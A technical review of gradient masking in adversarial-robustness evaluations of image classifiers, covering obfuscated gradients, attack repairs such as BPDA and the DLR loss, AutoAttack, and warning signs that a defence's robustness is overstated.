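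In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, inventors of defensive distillation, accepted that the original method destroys the gradients that attacks need instead of reducing the model's error. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, attacks crafted on substitute networks did about as well as direct attacks. Papernot and McDaniel took this as evidence that the revised version does not mask gradients, though they called the evaluation preliminary.

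### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

After distillation, researchers began routinely testing new defences with iterative attacks, and many defences seemed to pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model from its own paper.

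They distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because part of the model has no derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the model, or the processing before it, is random. The gradient from a single run is then a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a defence that runs a neural network many times in a loop before it classifies the image.

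Confusingly, the zero gradient from a saturated loss fits the description of a shattered gradient better than that of a vanishing one, because its cause is numerical.

The table gives five of the results. The radius is 0.031 under the maximum norm, except for the input transformations, which use a Euclidean measure.

| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
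|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, one per threshold, where a digit is one if the value exceeds that threshold and zero otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, so the encoding's gradient is zero between thresholds. The defence's inventors therefore wrote their own attack for encoded images and also used it for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The resulting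 network kept 80% accuracy under that attack.

In the defence's original evaluation, adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than attacks with full access to the model did. Full access should make an attack at least as effective, so this was a sign that those attacks were weak. Athalye and colleagues left the model unchanged but replaced the encoding's steps with ramps when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. The same kind of adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They attribute this to training against a weak attack, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

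Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off some of a network's units on every run. It is more likely to keep units with large outputs, and it scales up the ones it keeps. The original tests used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step of an iterative attack and reported that accuracy fell to 0%.

However, they had attacked an incorrect re-implementation of SAP. Dhillon, SAP's first author, and Carlini, who had re-implemented the defence for the attack, later published a correction together. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that SAP averages its outputs over many runs, a step the re-implementation left out. To match SAP's accuracy of about 83% on unperturbed images, the re-implementation had to draw twice as many units per layer as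 SAP prescribes, which weakened the defence.

The 2018 attack mostly failed on the correct version, reaching the chosen wrong class on fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which again suggested masking. Dhillon and Carlini then kept the pruning when they ran the network but ignored it when they computed the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion about SAP was therefore correct, although the published evidence for it was wrong. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both teams had released their code.

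PixelDefend tries to remove a perturbation before classification. It uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to move the input towards a more probable image nearby. Attacking the whole system turned out to be feasible, although PixelDefend's inventors had dismissed this because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. An attack over many random choices also turned out to be feasible against random resizing and padding, although that defence's inventors had called it "computationally impossible".

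Defense-GAN, which works on a similar principle to PixelDefend, was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. They also showed that its generative model can produce adversarial examples. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, but the real one alters them, so they don't directly work against it.

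Some of the defenders qualified their claims. The researchers who proposed the input transformations said one transformation, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds the image. Those who developed one of the seven defences, a detection method, said they had never intended it as a defence.

Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. The other kept 15% at a radius of 0.015, close to the 16% its paper claimed.

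### Masking that training produces

Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking if the attack used in training is too weak. When each training image gets a single FGSM step, the network can reduce its loss either by becoming robust or by distorting the loss surface so that the FGSM step produces a harmless perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out this second solution in 2018.

Papernot and colleagues' black-box paper contains an early example. They trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a radius of 0.15 and attacked it at a radius of 0.3. FGSM fooled the network on 10.12% of images when it used the network's own gradients and on 38.54% when it used those of a substitute model. When they trained at a radius of 0.3, the two figures were 0.91% and 1.31%.

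*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compares several CIFAR-10 networks under weak and strong attacks. The table gives their accuracies at an attack radius of 8/255. The accuracies come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests that Gomes used only about 200 test images, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

| Attack and radius used in training | Unperturbed images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
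|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM, 8/255, successful run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255, failed run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two middle rows show two runs of the same training method. One produced a network about as robust as the PGD-trained one, and the other produced a network with no measured robustness to PGD. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and testing only with FGSM would make the failed network look like the better one. In the last row, accuracy is higher under FGSM than on unperturbed images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the network has presumably learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

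These networks still have nonzero gradients. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that it rises sharply very close to the image and then quickly falls. FGSM's full-length step overshoots the peak, but PGD's shorter steps can still find a damaging perturbation.

Single-step training does not always end this way. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started each FGSM step from a random point in the ball, and their published network had 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in Gomes's tests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) later found that the random start does not reliably prevent the collapse, and proposed a penalty that keeps gradients at nearby points aligned.

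PGD can also overestimate robustness. Gomes tested two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, which kept 73.5% and 67.5% accuracy under PGD. Both fell to 39.0% under AutoAttack. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD could turn every image grey, so it should have reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial Interpolation still kept 4%.

Logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach and colleagues found that the two variants that need less compute mostly made PGD's search harder without making the network robust. The variant that pairs an image with its own adversarial example seemed to help, but by much less than its inventors claimed.

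TRADES adversarial training showed only a small rounding effect in Yu and colleagues' tests, but it can also mask gradients under some settings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$, the weight on the adversarial part of the loss. A good result for one TRADES network therefore doesn't guarantee that one trained with different settings is free of masking.

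### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens each example's gradient to a length of at most $C$, the clipping norm, and adds random noise in proportion to $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, before updating the weights. DP-SGD was not designed to defend against adversarial examples, but Tursynbek and colleagues had reported that some settings also made networks more robust to gradient attacks.

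In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the test on MNIST with two small networks, one similar to Tursynbek and colleagues' and one based on the older LeNet. When the first network was trained with high noise and a clipping norm of 10, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. They then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted class. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the prediction wrong.

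With $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 10$, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 98.3% of images within a Euclidean distance of 1, compared with 19.1% for the same network trained without privacy. The settings that had looked robust under PGD were among the most fragile. The private networks had a larger share of zero gradients across their layers, and their nonzero gradients could be much larger than normal.

Boenisch and colleagues also deliberately looked for settings that would produce gradient masking. In three networks trained with such settings, most gradients were zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, but it needed a perturbation of between 1.34 and 1.82, compared with 1.20 for a network trained without privacy. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 80.7% to 95.3% of the images within a distance of 1. An attack with a 100% success rate can therefore still make a network look more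 robust than it is, if the perturbations it finds are larger than necessary.

They conclude that private training generally reduces robustness, but their results are mixed. LeNet showed no plateau under PGD. With a clipping norm of 1, the other network was slightly harder to break than its non-private version under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and also under the Boundary Attack at a distance of 2. Their evidence for masking is strongest with a high clipping norm and a lot of noise.

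### Diffusion-based purification

Some purification defences work like PixelDefend but use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. These defences add noise to an image and then use the diffusion model to remove it. The best known is DiffPure, which appeared in 2022.

An attack on the whole system has to compute a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and storing the intermediate results of every step can take more memory than is available. Some researchers instead used the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate states by working backwards, and others computed the gradient through a process with fewer steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that the gradients of a shortened process differ from the exact ones. It also reports that AutoAttack succeeded less often against these defences than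 PGD with gradients averaged over several random runs.

*ADBM* (2024) judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its attack computes the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, and it uses many steps and many random runs. Du and colleagues found a gap between DiffAttack and their own exact-gradient attack, which suggests how much the gradient can matter, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

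The amount of noise also affects how easily an attacker can compute the gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a moderate number of diffusion steps gave higher robust accuracy than a small number, and attributed this partly to gradients being easier to compute through a short process. Some of the apparent benefit of longer purification may therefore come from gradient masking.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) challenge the idea that purification removes adversarial perturbations at all. In *DiffBreak*, they argue that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect targets the diffusion model, so the "purified" image is itself adversarial. *DiffBreak* attributes the earlier, higher robustness figures to inaccurate gradients and to testing each adversarial image with only one random purification, which ignores an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. The defence collapsed when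 both errors were corrected.

Other work supports the view that randomness provides much of the protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested attacks in a setting without the randomness and concluded that the models mostly avoid effective attack directions and do little to remove perturbations. Averaging gradients over random runs doesn't fully overcome the randomness. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *DiffHammer* that gradients from different purifications can conflict, so their average may be a poor direction for the attack. The DiffHammer attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to break.

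Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by how similar the images look, not by the change to each pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That figure shows a serious weakness, but it can't be compared directly with accuracies at a radius of 8/255 because the threat model is different.

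*TARO* also proposes a new purification defence and reports that it remains substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack. The defence also stayed robust to adversarial images made against the DiffPure version. The second test is weak evidence, because images designed to defeat one defence may fail against another with different weaknesses.

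## Can an attack be repaired so that vanishing gradients no longer stop it?

An attacker who knows why the gradient is useless can usually repair the attack. If the loss is saturated, the attacker can choose a different loss. If part of the network has no useful slope, the attacker can use a smooth substitute for that part to get one. In a flat region, the attacker needs a better starting point or a search that doesn't use gradients.

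### Replacing a saturated loss

The simplest repair is to divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, as Carlini and Wagner did to break defensive distillation. Choosing $T$ is difficult because too small a value leaves the loss saturated and too large a value weakens the attack. Lee and Chandrakasan tried several temperatures on their small CIFAR-10 network, using FGSM with a radius of 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 19.50% without rescaling, 13.77% at $T = 10$ and 15.38% at $T = 100$.

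They lowered accuracy further, to 10.79%, by leaving the logits alone and changing the label. Instead of increasing the loss for the correct class $y$, the attack decreases the loss for the second most likely class, $o$. The gradient of that loss is

$$\sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_o.$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the gradient is close to $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_o$. This is the gradient of the margin, without the tiny factor that makes the usual gradient vanish. The choice of target matters, since aiming for the least likely class gave an accuracy of 17.62%.

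Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids the softmax altogether:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

The loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the network misclassifies the image. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the loss and its gradient by the same constant, so the signs of the gradient entries stay the same and PGD under the maximum norm takes the same steps. But Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient.

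Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator by that number, so the ratio stays the same. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The table compares the three losses for a correctly classified image whose logits are 5, 4 and 3, and for the same image after multiplying the logits by 30.

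| Loss | Logits 5, 4, 3 | Logits 150, 120, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | $9 \times 10^{-14}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to 0 |
| Margin loss | $-1$ | $-30$ |
| DLR | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ |

DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. Using the second-largest instead would make the numerator and denominator equal for every correctly classified image. The loss would be $-1$ for all of these images and its gradient would be zero, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) modifies DLR for its two-class classifiers.

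The targeted version of DLR steers the attack toward a chosen wrong class $t$. It replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$ and the denominator with $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$, so it needs at least four classes. With the original denominator, the loss would again be constant whenever the target was the third most likely class.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models, using their own version of PGD. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, robust accuracy with the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points higher than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

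### Supplying a slope where there is none

Changing the loss cannot repair an attack that fails because of step functions. For these, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the component $f$ that blocks the gradient with a similar smooth function $g$. For thermometer encoding, they replaced the steps with ramps. If $f$ changes its input only slightly, as many image-cleaning defences do, the attacker can treat its output as equal to its input and pass the gradient through unchanged.

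The attack still tests each perturbed image on the real network, so a poor choice of $g$ can make the attack fail but can't make a failed attack count as a success.

Lee and Chandrakasan applied BPDA to ordinary networks, replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, and max pooling with a smooth average that gives large values more weight. They combined this with the change of label and retested only the images that had survived the ordinary attack. The table shows accuracy at a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, house numbers and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. None of these networks had explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

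| Network and images | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, repaired | PGD, ordinary | PGD, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 28.66% | 6.89% | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| Wide 28-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Wide 28-layer network, house numbers | 49.74% | 34.30% | 4.06% | 3.69% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.22% |
| Wide 50-layer network, TinyImageNet | 19.78% | 2.88% | 2.02% | 0.36% |

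The repairs help FGSM much more than PGD, which already finds most of the adversarial examples without them. The ordinary PGD attack had as many random starts as the repaired one had attempts, to keep the comparison fair.

### Quantised and spiking networks

Attackers can avoid the zero gradients of a quantised network by making adversarial examples on a full-precision copy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) adds that such examples often work better on quantised networks than on full-precision ones.

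*AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of brain activity and found that direct attacks on 8-bit versions reduced accuracy about as much as adversarial examples made on the full-precision network. At a radius of 0.005, direct attacks reduced the accuracy of two 8-bit versions of one network to 22.57% and 22.52%, while the full-precision examples reduced it to 22.78% and 22.70%. For one 8-bit version, the gradient was almost parallel to the full-precision one, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. The exact derivative of rounding would have given a zero gradient, so the direct attack presumably used a substitute slope. Rounding therefore masks the gradient only if the attacker uses the exact derivative.

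Spiking neural networks are harder to attack because every unit is a step function. Each neuron adds up its inputs over time in a quantity called its potential, and sends a spike, a 1, when the potential passes a threshold. Otherwise it sends a 0. Training already requires a substitute for the missing slope, called a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]},$$

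where $u$ is the potential minus the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness of the curve. A sharp curve is closer to the real step but falls almost to zero a short distance from the threshold. A wide curve gives a usable slope further away but describes the step less accurately.

Attackers have often reused the surrogate gradient from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, and tries several surrogates until one succeeds. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the surrogate's sharpness separately for each neuron, time step and image during the attack.

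They measure how far a gradient has vanished by the area under the surrogate curve between $-|u|$ and $|u|$:

$$G(u) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha |u|\right).$$

This is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far from it. The attacker chooses a limit $A$ for its average and sets

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\tan(\pi A/2)}{\text{average of } |u|}.$$

With this $\alpha$, $G$ equals $A$ when $|u|$ is at its average. Because $G$ flattens out as $|u|$ grows, the average of $G$ is at most $A$. The surrogate is sharp and accurate for a neuron whose potential stays near the threshold, and wider for a neuron whose potential is usually far from it. The attack keeps a running average of $|u|$ to set $\alpha$.

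Wang and colleagues tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255, using a version of PGD with momentum and adaptive steps. The attack succeeded 75.11% of the time with the training surrogate and 88.44% with the adaptive one. Using a single well-chosen sharpness for all neurons gave 84.04%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from just tuning the surrogate for the attack. On a network with a different type of spiking neuron, the adaptive surrogate raised the success rate from 78.62% to 98.56%. When random spikes encoded the image, however, an older method did slightly better than the adaptive surrogate, at 63.60% against 62.84%.

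A short attack can make a poor surrogate look good. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposed another surrogate that adapts to the neurons' potentials, but in the newer tests, with 100 steps, it did worse than the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier ten-step comparisons may have favored surrogates that raise the loss quickly at first. Even with their own surrogate, success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps.

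### Better starting points and gradient-free search

In a truly flat region, an attack has to start somewhere else. If a fraction $q$ of the starting points in the ball lead PGD to an adversarial example, the chance that $n$ random starts all miss is $(1-q)^n$. In the one-pixel network described earlier, $q$ was one quarter, so ten starts would all miss less than 6% of the time. If $q$ were one in a million, a hundred starts would almost certainly all miss.

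Some networks have a usable gradient, but the attack needs many steps to succeed. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with excessive weight decay and attacked it with PGD under a Euclidean radius of 0.5. After five steps, the network kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network without weight decay. Running the attack for 100 steps removed this apparent advantage, reducing the network's accuracy to below 0.1%.

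When more steps are too expensive, a better start can help. They looked for the direction $d$ in which the gradient changes fastest, by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + \delta d) - \nabla_x L(x)}{\delta}.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and $\delta$ is a small number. Multiplying a random direction by $H$ turns it towards the direction of strongest curvature, and the attack starts in the resulting direction. This step takes two gradient computations. With five gradient computations in total, this method lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and a related method lowered it to 3.60%.

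Weak attacks had also distorted comparisons between networks. Under ordinary PGD, a CIFAR-10 network seemed 10.14 percentage points more robust than one a sixteenth as wide, but repairing the attack for zero loss and missing slopes reduced the gap to 0.41 points. In another test, removing most of a network's weights appeared to lower its robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the drop was less than 1 point under the repaired attacks. Saturated loss had inflated the original network's measured robustness more than the smaller network's. By contrast, the repairs lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

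Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps a change if it improves the attack's loss, which is computed from the network's scores. It needs many queries, but a saturated softmax or a step function doesn't stop it as long as the scores still vary.

This helped with k-winners-take-all, a defence in which each layer keeps only its largest outputs. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, making the logits jump. The defence's inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 32.34% with their best gradient attack and 20.44% with Square Attack. When they doubled Square Attack's queries to 10,000 and added ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

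### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

Since an evaluator often doesn't know in advance which problem a model has, Croce and Hein combined attacks with different weaknesses into AutoAttack. Two of these attacks use Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

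AutoAttack consists of:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks use the same settings for every model, so the evaluator can't weaken the test by tuning them badly.

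AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of 49 deterministic models, and by more than 30 points for 8 of those. It failed to lower the figure for only one model, where its result was 0.03 points higher than the published one. That published figure came from an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation. A version of AutoAttack for randomised models lowered the published figures for all nine that Croce and Hein tested, seven of them by more than 10 points.

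The table shows robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 defences at a radius of about 8/255.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy in training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
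| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one of these models. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unperturbed images. Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack, but it came almost 12 points short of Square Attack on k-winners-take-all. For PGD adversarial training, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other.

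### When the margin itself misleads the attack

The margin loss fixes saturation, but its gradient can still point the wrong way. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that has one input and two classes. The input is $x = 0$, the correct class is 1, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to 2 in either direction. The margin loss is $z_2 - z_1$.

Suppose that near zero, moving right lowers $z_1$ at a rate of 3 and $z_2$ at a rate of 1. The loss rises at a rate of 2, so the attack moves right. But $z_1$ is still above $z_2$ when the attack reaches $x = 2$, so the classifier is still correct. Moving left lowers the loss at first, but $z_2$ eventually overtakes $z_1$, so an attack in that direction would succeed. The larger slope of $z_1$ determines which way the attack moves, although following the slope of $z_2$ would have worked. The gradient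 is accurate and not small, but it only reflects how the loss changes close to the input.

For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the Margin Decomposition attack follows only one part of the margin loss. It either raises the largest wrong logit or lowers the correct one, alternating between restarts. The remaining 80 steps use the full loss. Both stages begin with large steps so that the attack can leave the area where gradients are misleading before it refines the perturbation.

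The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The results with 100 restarts use 1,000 of the test images and 400 steps per restart.

| Defence | PGD, 5 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 70.70% | 45.07% |
| Feature Scatter | 69.35% | 64.10% | 42.16% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 56.00% | 39.91% |
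| PGD adversarial training | 45.32% | not run | 44.70% |

Extra restarts barely helped, which suggests the misleading gradients cover much of the ball. Adding momentum to PGD made the first three defences look slightly more robust. Ma and colleagues also ran the usual checks for obfuscated gradients on these three and another badly affected defence, and found no clear warning sign in any of the four.

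One cause seems to be label smoothing, which trains a network to give every wrong class the same small probability. An experiment compared the same network trained with and without it. With ordinary training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but Margin Decomposition still reduced accuracy to 0%. With PGD adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Smoothing had therefore made PGD less effective without a matching gain in robustness.

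Imbalanced gradients are a serious problem for anyone who relies on PGD alone, but a minor one for AutoAttack on the 17 defences that Ma and colleagues tested, perhaps because AutoAttack aims for nine different wrong classes. When they replaced two of its four attacks with their own, the largest improvement on any defence was 0.40 percentage points, and on two defences their combination did slightly worse.

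### A front end that resisted AutoAttack's gradient attacks

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found a much larger failure. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier. The front end has a skip connection that adds the input image back after its layers, so its output is almost the same as its input. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very low learning rate.

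This design should not block gradients, because every part is differentiable and engineers add skip connections to help gradients flow. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255, using the standard classifier ResNet-18. In the last row, the system picks one of three such models at random each time it receives an image.

| Model | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone | PGD bypassing the front end |
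|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | not applicable |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 75% (gradient attacks only) | 1% | 0% |
| Three with front ends, chosen at random | 91% | 89% | 70% (randomised version plus Square Attack) | 74% | 3% |

The last column uses BPDA. Since the front end hardly changes the image, the attack computes the gradient of the classifier alone, then tests the perturbed image on the whole system. Adversarial examples made on the classifier alone also transferred to the whole system.

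Square Attack exposed the single model immediately, so the full AutoAttack would have shown that it wasn't robust. Square Attack was much less effective against the random ensemble, probably because the scores change whenever the system picks a different model, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to the image has helped. But randomness alone didn't stop gradient attacks. Without front ends, PGD reduced the accuracy of a random ensemble of three ResNet-18 classifiers to 2%, since the same perturbations fooled all three. The front ends stopped gradient attacks and the randomness hindered Square Attack, so the combination largely withstood both.

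The gap grew when Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers that had been adversarially trained at a radius of 2/255. A random ensemble of these kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's randomised gradient attacks and Square Attack together, but only 18.2% under the transfer attack. The best entry at the time on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but a researcher who ran AutoAttack privately could easily have mistaken this ensemble for a breakthrough.

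Boytsov and colleagues examined the gradients of a larger classifier with a front end and found that they had not vanished. None were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% were smaller than 0.01 in size, a share similar to the bare classifier's. The front end made the most extreme values 10 to 100 times larger. Boytsov and colleagues say gradient masking causes the resistance to attack, but they don't explain how such brief training produces the masking. A new loss or more precise arithmetic would probably not have repaired the attack, because the gradients were large enough to use but pointed in unhelpful directions.

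### Why a stronger attack cannot settle the question

Each successful repair lowers the upper bound on true robust accuracy, but failing to find more adversarial examples doesn't prove that none are left. AutoAttack lowered the bound for k-winners-take-all from 52.4% to 18.50%, but a longer run of Square Attack lowered it further, to 8.0%.

Agreement between attacks is useful evidence if the attacks have different weaknesses, but a model can defeat several of them at once. The gradient attacks and Square Attack both left the adversarially trained random ensemble with more than 90% accuracy, which overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least 72 percentage points. The bypass worked because Boytsov and colleagues knew that the front end barely changed the image, a fact that AutoAttack's fixed procedure doesn't use.

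Even a carefully repaired attack can overestimate robustness, and this error can't be detected from the attack results alone. Lee and Chandrakasan tested an MNIST network at a radius of 0.4. Ordinary PGD gave a robust accuracy of 54.96%, and their repairs lowered it to 54.09%. They used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact value, which was 52.40%. The repairs had therefore removed only about a third of the error.

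## How can a false reading be detected without an exact answer?

Some results are impossible for an attack that finds every adversarial example. If an evaluator sees such a result, the attack is missing adversarial examples, and the measured robust accuracy may be too high. Seeing none is much weaker evidence that the measurement is accurate, because an attack can miss adversarial examples without producing any of these results.

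### The standard warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that a model is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. An iterated attack should do at least as well, so a worse result suggests that it has become stuck.
- A black-box attack, including one transferred from another model, succeeds more often than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must be a poor one.
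- Accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation radius is unlimited. The attacker could then replace the image with anything, so adversarial examples certainly exist.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Even 100,000 random points should not beat a deliberate search.
- A much larger radius barely raises the attack's success rate, although it allows many more perturbations.

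Carlini and colleagues add a check for convergence. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further, the shorter attack stopped too early. They also advise combining attacks image by image, because averages can hide a problem. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 60 images out of 100 and a gradient-free attack breaks 40. The gradient attack breaks more images, as expected, but if the gradient-free attack breaks 15 that the gradient attack missed, robust accuracy is at most 25%, not 40%.

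If any attack breaks an image at the stated radius after the white-box attack has failed on it, the reported accuracy was too high. If the white-box attack fails at unlimited radius, that shows only that it misses some perturbations, which may all lie far outside the stated radius.

The choice of gradient-free attack also matters. Attacks that use the model's scores can fail if the model rounds them, but the Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks too. Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble later defeated one such attack, Square Attack.

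Convergence is especially weak evidence that an attack worked, because an attack with a zero gradient converges immediately. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, PGD gave the same misleading accuracy at every step size.

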